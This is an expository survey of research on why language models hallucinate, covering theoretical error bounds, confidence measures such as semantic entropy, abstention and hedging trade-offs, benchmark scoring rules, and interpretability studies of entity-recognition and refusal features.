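*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result. It gives the example of a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, about half of the similar statements that a calibrated model generates should be false. The model in the proof has no prompts and no option to abstain. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Its simplest lower bound on the error rate subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which leaves almost nothing, while the 2025 version subtracts only 2/364.

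### Tests of the single-appearance result

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is compatible with the error rate being lower than the share of records that appeared once.

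This is weaker support than the straight line makes it seem, because some of a bigram model's errors come from its short memory and not from missing facts. It can join the first half of one true record to the second half of another. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory made fewer errors, and that the relationship varied considerably between model types.

They also repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, to make models overconfident about those examples. This reduced errors by up to 40%, with statistically significant reductions in six of eight settings. The result is consistent with the bound, since a larger $\delta$ lowers the minimum error rate. But miscalibration doesn't reduce errors by itself. It helps when the extra probability goes to facts that the model has learned, but not when it goes to a false answer, as in the model that gives 0.9 to a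 wrong date.

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) examines whether a model could avoid errors just by giving up calibration. It defines innovation as the total probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and very few are true, most of the unseen statements the model generates will be false, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, if a model puts 30% of its probability on unseen birthdays for unseen people, those statements alone should produce an expected error rate of about 0.3 × 364/365. This result covers a model that always gives one wrong date, for which the bound based on $\delta$ was weak.

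More training data would not help such a model unless it also made up fewer statements. However, the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true does not cover statements a model could work out. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can produce a correct sum that is not in its training data. Kalai and Vempala likewise found no statistical reason for models to make errors on facts that follow rules.

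### How abstention escapes the bound

"I don't know" is a valid string, so a model that always outputs it makes no errors. Suppose the source text always states the person's birthday. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 and the source gives it 0, and this mismatch makes $\delta = 1$. There are now two valid strings, and $\text{err}_{iiv}$ is still 1/2 because the classifier rejects the true date. The bound becomes $1 - 2/364 - 1$, which is below zero, so it allows an error rate of zero.

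Adding more abstentions to the training text is not enough to prevent these errors, because a calibrated model learns how often people abstain, not that it should abstain whenever it lacks the answer. Suppose the source answers "I don't know" 80% of the time and states the date 20% of the time. A calibrated model that has not seen the date will also abstain 80% of the time and guess the other 20%. Its error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, and the bound is 0.2 − 2/364, or 19.5%.

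*Why language models hallucinate* describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. Its example of a system that doesn't hallucinate is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" when neither applies. Later training could teach a language model to abstain more often, although the paper argues that the usual ways of grading answers discourage this.

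### What the theorem leaves open about the computation

The bound depends on probabilities and numbers of strings, not on layers, neurons or weights. It therefore applies to any distribution fitted to text, whether a transformer, a bigram model or some future design produces it. This generality makes the theorem a good explanation of why to expect errors, but it does not describe the computation behind any particular error.

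To show that the bound is nearly as high as possible, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that treats known and unknown facts differently. It memorizes every answer in its training data. If a question has a stored answer, the model reproduces it as often as the source would give one, and otherwise abstains. If a question has no stored answer, the model sometimes abstains and sometimes picks an answer at random. All of its errors come from these random picks. The theorem holds for this model as well as for a transformer, so the theorem cannot be evidence that right and wrong answers come from the same procedure or pathway. That evidence has to come from examining actual models.

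The theorem has a more definite implication for internal traces, which cannot identify a lucky guess. If a model guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers, about one guess will be right, but nothing inside the model could distinguish it from the others, because the true date never affected the weights. A probe might still predict that answers about strangers are usually wrong, if the hidden states for strangers differ from those for Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears in many texts. Kalai and Vempala say their theorem is consistent with earlier research that detected hallucinations from a model's probabilities and internal state, since even an ideal predictor would generate guesses if it were optimized only to match text.

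The classifier in the proof uses only the final probabilities, so $\text{err}_{iiv}$ would also be 1/2 for a model that represented the true date in a hidden state but still gave every date a probability of 1/365.

### Errors that missing facts do not explain

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but they aren't well explained by facts that appear only once in the training data. A published article usually appears many times online, for example in reference lists and on its authors' pages. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles. Their theorem still applies, because a poor model also makes mistakes on the Is-It-Valid task.

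Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. The word "DEEPSEEK" contains one D, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. Models receive the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and counted correctly. The two models probably had similar training text, so missing facts are an unlikely cause of the error.

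An old type of language model predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of". If its options are "her mind" and "his mind", it must give each the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong half the time on average. With only one wrong option, $|V|/|E|$ is 1 and the main bound gives no useful minimum error rate. A separate theorem for multiple-choice questions gives the correct minimum of 1/2.

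Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a different explanation that could also cover references. They assume perfect training data and count every claim outside it as false, so a model could in principle reject everything it has not seen. The only constraint is memory. They prove that a model which accepts every true statement, and also accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of the false ones, needs at least about

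$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ bits per fact}$$

when facts are rare among plausible claims. With 3 bits per fact it must accept one false claim in eight, and with 10 bits about one in a thousand. If there are a million false claims for every fact, 10 bits still leave roughly a thousand accepted falsehoods per fact. The model could accept fewer of them by also rejecting some facts. Abstaining on everything remains possible, but abstaining only on what the model has not learned takes memory.

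Guo and Li also worked out the best use of limited memory for a model that must give each claim a probability of being true and is trained with the logarithmic loss. The best strategy gives high confidence to all facts, the same high confidence to some false claims, and zero to the other false claims. They observed this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on the identification numbers of real books.

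At that optimum, nothing inside the model would distinguish a false claim made with high confidence from a fact. If something did, the model could use it to lower its loss, so it would not yet be at the optimum. Likewise, when a bird detector's score equals the true probability, its hidden states add no information beyond the score. Real models may fall well short of the optimum, and a probe could then find differences that their output probabilities do not reflect.

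## Using confidence to answer, hedge or abstain

In Guo and Li's analysis, an ideal model with limited memory is as confident in some falsehoods as in facts. Actual models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and a program can use this to withhold doubtful answers. How well this works depends on how the program measures confidence and how many right answers it withholds along with the wrong ones.

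### Token probabilities and self-ratings

The simplest confidence score is the probability that a model gave to its own answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If the three words of "It is Canberra" are tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.36. Much of the apparent doubt comes from the first token, because the model could also have begun with "Canberra" or "The capital". Longer answers also tend to have smaller products, so researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.71 here. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical support.

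A model can also rate its own answer. In the P(True) method, the model generates several answers. It then receives a prompt that lists them all, repeats the most probable one, and asks whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false. The probability the model assigns to "a" is the confidence score.

One can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models to do this and to report 0 whenever they gave no factual answer. Depending on the model, they did so after 7% to 80% of their abstentions. When Claude 5 Sonnet didn't report 0, it mostly gave numbers like 95% or 98%, which Şenol and colleagues think expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. A stated number may therefore measure something other than the chance that an answer is right.

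### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing often gives different answers on different runs. Farquhar and colleagues measure this variation with semantic entropy, which takes four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model compares them in pairs, and two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in one group.
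3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. If the token probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the ten answers instead.
4. Calculate the entropy of the group probabilities $P(C_i)$:

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia ten times and says Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. If it answers Canberra all ten times, each in a different wording, the answers form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

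This score applies to the question as a whole, so an entropy of 0.90 gives the same warning whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Sydney". The method can also separate answers that should be grouped together. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues sampled one more answer at a low temperature, graded it, and measured how well each confidence score ranked right answers above wrong ones. They used five sets of questions and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, for 30 combinations.

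| Confidence score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.687 |

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random draw. (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the same word for errors that recur however the question is worded.) Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations have a different mechanism from errors a model repeats because its training text was false or its reasoning is systematically faulty. The experiment doesn't test this, since it only recorded whether answers were right. It does show that many wrong answers come from questions on which the model's probability is spread over several meanings. This spread is a sign of likely error that a program can detect from the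 outputs alone.

### Errors that repeat

In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar acknowledged the method's main limitation: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for ten correct answers.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether they recur and how probable their tokens are, to predict which kind of check can detect them.

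| | Answer varies between runs | Same answer on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Low token probability | agreement between runs, or token probability | token probability |
| High token probability | agreement between runs | neither |

A separate model used as a judge could in principle catch errors of any kind, including those in the last cell. But it may have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

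Chauhan tested all three kinds of check on 500 questions from each of several collections. The table gives the AUROC of the best check of each kind. Chauhan chose the best checks using the same questions on which they were scored, so these figures are slightly too high.

| Questions | Model | Agreement between runs | Token probability or P(True) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
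| Trivia | GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Trivia | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Famous and obscure subjects | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Famous and obscure subjects | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Unanswerable | GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Unanswerable | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

On trivia, the checks worked much better for the small Llama model than for the two stronger ones. Chauhan attributes this to larger models having more errors of the kind they repeat with high probability. On unanswerable questions, every check was close to guessing, because the models made up answers and repeated them consistently. Chauhan recommends filtering out such questions before calculating any confidence score. A probe on an intermediate layer of Llama-3-8B still found a weak signal, so the failure of all three checks doesn't prove that the errors left no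 internal trace.

Some errors contradict the model's own answers to other questions. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car must be there to be washed. In a larger test, models had to choose which of two similar scientists fitted a description containing one decisive fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations. Models made many of these errors even though they gave the relevant facts correctly when asked for them separately. Asking for the underlying facts could therefore expose an error that repeating the original question would not.

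### How many right answers abstention costs

A language model's confidence can be calibrated and still not help find errors, like the program that labels every photograph 0.4. If a model is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6, using that score to avoid even one error would require withholding every answer, including the 60% that are right.

*Why language models hallucinate* points out that abstention can prevent hallucinations. But Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that it withholds too many correct answers. In the published results they reviewed, confidence scores for factual questions typically had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

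They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. On 1,000 questions, the model would go from 750 correct and 250 wrong answers to 360 correct, 50 wrong and 590 abstentions. The 50 wrong answers are 5% of all questions but about 12% of the 410 the model still answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the same reduction in errors would mean discarding about 28% of the correct answers, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95.

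However, the AUROC alone does not determine how many right answers are lost when errors are reduced. A score could place 42% of the errors below every right answer but rank the remaining errors no better than chance. Its AUROC would be 0.42 + 0.58/2, which is also 0.71. A program could use this score to cut errors from 25% to 14.5% without losing any right answers, but cutting them to 5% would lose about 66% of the right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish the full curve of valid answers against errors.

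An experiment by Kalai and colleagues allows a comparison with actual models. They tested four models on the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark, with and without a simple consistency check. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it outputs the first, and otherwise it abstains. The published scores imply the following results.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Right answers lost |
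|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 8% |

For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors but also 14% of the right answers. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, removing the same share of errors would also remove more than a third of the right answers. As a yes-or-no detector, the check has an AUROC of about 0.77, which is within the range they report, so abstention can be worthwhile even with a moderate AUROC. But in most of the remaining errors the two answers agreed, and the check cannot remove those.

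### What later training does to calibration

*Why language models hallucinate* reports OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probability the model gave an option closely matched how often options with that probability were right. After reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others, the match was much worse.

A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, three answers have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right. A model that gives them those probabilities is calibrated, but if it samples its answer, it will be right with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If it always picks the first answer, it will be right with probability 0.6. Training that rewards only right answers therefore favours raising the first answer's probability towards 1, even though that answer is still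 right only 60% of the time.

Training can also worsen discrimination. If it pushes the best answers to an easy question and a harder one towards a probability of 1, the two answers get nearly the same score, and rescaling can't recover the difference. Yona and colleagues describe growing evidence that standard post-training makes models more overconfident, and they list how to preserve the signal from before post-training as an open problem. They also cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models but hallucinated more.

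### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for a wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability $p$, its expected score is $p - (1-p)L$. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and setting the penalty to $L = t/(1-t)$. The expected score is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

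The expected score for answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when confidence exceeds the threshold. This rule is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $1-t$. The table shows the expected score for an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
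| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | abstain |

(The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

Most tests of language models use the scoring rule in the first row. They give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. *Why language models hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing errors.

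Grading by accuracy alone can rank a less reliable model higher. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in each question, as some exams do. They tested this with the same four models and consistency check. The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy grading, but raised every score when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5's score of 0.18 would have been 0.05 under the same penalty if the prompt had not mentioned it.

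But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. The models answered too often even though the prompt included the penalty for a mistake.

The experiment shows that the grading rule can determine whether a method for reducing errors looks like an improvement. It involved no retraining, so it doesn't test the larger claim that current benchmarks cause hallucinations to persist. Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely state a threshold, and that the right one depends on the situation. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people an elevator can carry.

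### Hedging instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that models still give doubtful answers but word them as doubtful. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, meaning false information given without an appropriate qualification. A model that outputs "Canberra" in six runs out of ten might answer "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain."

To measure whether a model does this, they compare two numbers for each claim. The first, intrinsic confidence, is the share of $k$ repeated answers $A_1, \dots, A_k$ that do not contradict the claim $A$:

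$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The other is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim based only on how the response words it. In practice, another language model estimates this. A response with one claim has a faithfulness of

$$1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{conf}(A)|$$

If the model's confidence in Canberra is 0.6 and it states the answer flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, faithfulness is 0.6. A hedge that readers would take to mean 60% raises faithfulness to 1. When researchers average faithfulness with equal weight on each confidence level, a model scores 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

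Hedging avoids the main drawback of abstention, the loss of correct answers. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them loses about 60 correct ones, while hedging keeps them. Hedging also lets people with different stakes use different thresholds, so someone doing a quiz might accept an answer given with 60% confidence that a pharmacist would look up.

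The proposal is also easier to satisfy than factual accuracy, since the wording only has to match the model's own confidence. But it doesn't correct errors that the model repeats. A model that answers "Sydney" every time would state it without hedging and still be perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

The new definition can also make progress look greater than it is. Adding "I think" to a false statement changes it from a hallucination to a hedged error, but the statement is still false. The hedge helps users only if they notice it and act on it. Adding the same hedge to every answer would not help, because it would not tell users which answers to check.

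Yona and colleagues also consider the objection that users may prefer decisive answers and may find constant qualification tiresome. They reply that a model can hedge locally, for example by flagging one date or one line of code, and that the proposal doesn't apply to creative writing. Another objection is that work on hedging would take effort away from making models more knowledgeable. They answer that the two are complementary and that companies already have strong reasons to improve models' knowledge.

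A more basic objection is that models may already represent the truth internally, in which case better probes could separate right answers from wrong ones and make hedging less necessary. Yona and colleagues conjecture that no single representation of truth covers all obscure facts, but low AUROCs from existing methods can't rule out a better method.

Teaching a model to hedge is also difficult. Training examples are fixed, but what the model knows changes during training. An example that teaches it to say "I don't know" may concern a fact it has since learned, and would then teach it to express doubt about something it knows. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of using its confidence. And a single confidence score can't show why an answer is uncertain. The model should ask for clarification if the question is ambiguous,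 but say it doesn't know if it lacks a fact.

According to Yona and colleagues, a program with access to a search engine still needs a confidence score to decide when to search and whether to trust a result that conflicts with the model's own answer. Without a good measure of confidence, it may search for facts the model already has or fail to look up ones the model lacks.

### Accuracy, errors and abstention in late 2026

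*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, is one of the few prominent benchmarks that penalize wrong answers. Its index runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0. This corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering.

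In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Subtracting its index from its accuracy shows that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly, which leaves about 10% with neither a right nor a wrong answer. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score 68 − 3 × 22, or 2, barely better than always abstaining. With a penalty of 9, always abstaining would be far better.

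Scores have risen quickly. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best index listed by Artificial Analysis, 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its index of 20 implies that about 37% of its answers were wrong. The company has since revised the test, so the comparison is approximate.

A low error rate alone is weak evidence of a model's knowledge, because a model can avoid errors by abstaining. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right one. In one set of its results, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Small models can also do well on questions where abstaining is always right. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe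 and allowed "NA" as an answer. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, made up an answer in 0.5% of cases, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models on a wider range of difficult questions in August 2026. The 3,000 questions were about invented people and things, events after a model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and documents from which the answer had been removed. The models could not search or write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows five of the models.

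| Model | Abstained or hedged | Right without a hedge | Wrong without a hedge | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% | 42% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 4% | 39% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% | 37% |

These rates are much worse than they would be in ordinary use, because the model had no way to answer half the questions correctly. A program sorted the responses, and a check against human judgments showed that it exaggerated the differences between models. When Şenol and colleagues put the missing text back into the documents, nearly all the models found the answer, so inability to read the documents does not explain the made-up answers.

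Calibration error here measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, counting only answers without a hedge. Across the 14 models, it did not reliably correlate with how often they abstained or hedged, although a sample this small could miss a moderate correlation. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best calibration but the second-lowest rate of abstaining or hedging, and it gave false answers without any qualification to 63% of the questions.

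## Internal signals of whether a model knows the subject

A model that abstains on one question and guesses at another must compute something different for each. Researchers have looked for this difference in hidden states, and their findings are the strongest evidence that some errors differ internally from correct answers. But a signal that a model recognizes a subject, or is about to refuse, is different from a signal that its answer is right.

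### Three steps in recalling a fact

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They found three steps:

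1. The feed-forward parts of the early layers add information about the subject, Beats Music, to the hidden state at its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's hidden state.

To observe the first step, they converted the subject's hidden state into token scores, the way the model's last layer does. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "retired". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it.

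For the other two steps, they blocked attention from the last token to parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in later layers.

Geva and colleagues saw attention heads extract the attribute in about 70% of predictions, so this is not the only way models reach an answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that Qwen models rely more on attention. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their experiments can't show which steps change when a model is wrong.

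### Two points at which recall can fail

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, used about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries to study how three models make factual errors. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the right one had ever ranked in the top 1% of tokens in the feed-forward output at the subject. If it had not, they called the mistake an enrichment error, because the early layers had retrieved too little about the subject. If it had, they called it an extraction error, because the later layers had failed to select the right attribute.

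Extraction errors made up 78% of Llama-2's mistakes and 33% of GPT-J's. The exact shares depend on the cut-off for counting a right answer as retrieved, which for Llama-2 is the top 320 of about 32,000 tokens.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether these parts of the network cause the errors. They added random noise to the subject until the right answer became more likely than the wrong one, then restored one piece of the original computation at a time to see which pieces brought the error back. For enrichment errors, the pieces that did so were mostly feed-forward outputs in the lower layers.

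In an enrichment error, the model's processing differs from that behind a correct answer early in the network, before the model has chosen any attribute. In an extraction error, the early layers retrieve substantial information about the right answer, much as they do when the model answers correctly.

### Features for known and unknown subjects

If the early layers retrieve little about an obscure subject, later layers might be able to detect this. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a hidden state $x$ as a sum of directions from a long, fixed list:

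$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m + b$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and its activation $a_j$ is how much of that direction the hidden state contains. Training keeps most activations at zero, so a few directions account for each hidden state. Researchers call these directions features and label them by reading the text that activates them.

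Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They scored each feature by the share of known subjects on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known subjects and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85.

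The best features worked for all four types of subject and were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

They tested whether these features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

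$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Adding the unknown-subject direction made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-subject direction had a weaker effect on average, but it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write the unknown-subject direction into the hidden state, it refused far less often.

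The features also affect recall. Some of the attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-subject direction reduced that attention even when the subject was known. The model may use the same heads for both kinds of subject but to different degrees, and a strict version of the same-pathway reading would need to allow for this.

These experiments shifted the hidden state by about twice its own size, and the effects were weaker in the larger models. The labels are also imperfect, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail to recall one fact about a subject it otherwise knows well.

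These features are linked to errors by definition, because a subject counted as "unknown" only if the model got every tested answer about it wrong. A feature that detects unknown subjects therefore signals one large class of errors, but it may not separate right answers from wrong ones in general. Ferrando and colleagues searched for a feature that did, excluding refusals, and the best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. That feature was also active on news reports of undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

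### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how recognition of a subject affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, answers or refuses. They built a replacement model that imitates Haiku's feed-forward parts with 30 million features and traced how those features influence one another on a given prompt. They then tested the resulting diagrams by changing features in Haiku itself.

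One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the usual chat format, Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologized and said that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues explain the refusal, and the model's correct answer about Michael Jordan, as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. These features promote an apology.
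2. The name "Michael Jordan" activates features for known subjects and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. "Michael Batkin" does not.
3. Other features, related to sport, promote the name of a sport. They prevail for Jordan but lose to the apology for Batkin.

Activating the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

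The study also traced a false answer that Haiku gave without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. The known-subject and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused to answer.

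These experiments often required changes much larger than the features' normal activations. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, although the diagram suggested it might be. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. The study therefore cannot show how many of Haiku's false answers arise this way.

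### What goes wrong in a misfire

A simple rule can reproduce all three cases. Suppose recognition has a strength $k$ between 0 and 10, the refusal signal is $10-k$, and the model refuses when that signal is above 5. The numbers below are invented.

| Question | Recognition $k$ | Refusal signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | 9 | 1 | right answer |
| Michael Batkin's sport | 0 | 10 | refusal |
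| A paper by Karpathy | 6 | 4 | wrong answer |

Reducing $k$ from 6 to 3 in the last case would raise the refusal signal to 7 and produce a refusal, as in the experiment. The error requires no separate routine. Under the rule, Karpathy's name counts as evidence that the model has the answer, which is misleading here because a model can recognize a researcher's name without being able to recall a paper by that researcher. If the recognition signal itself is wrong, it is wrong in the same way as a bird detector that gives a leaf a score of 0.8.

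On this account, a misfire uses the same procedure as a correct answer and shares much of its pathway, but it can still leave a trace, since $k$ is lower for Karpathy than for Jordan. The trace could not be used to identify every error, because asking which field Karpathy works in might produce the same recognition strength and a correct answer.

The circuit also explains why Haiku answered, but not why it chose that particular title. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that once the model was committed to answering, it guessed a plausible title based on Karpathy's association with deep learning. The same process might have produced a correct answer for a better-known author.

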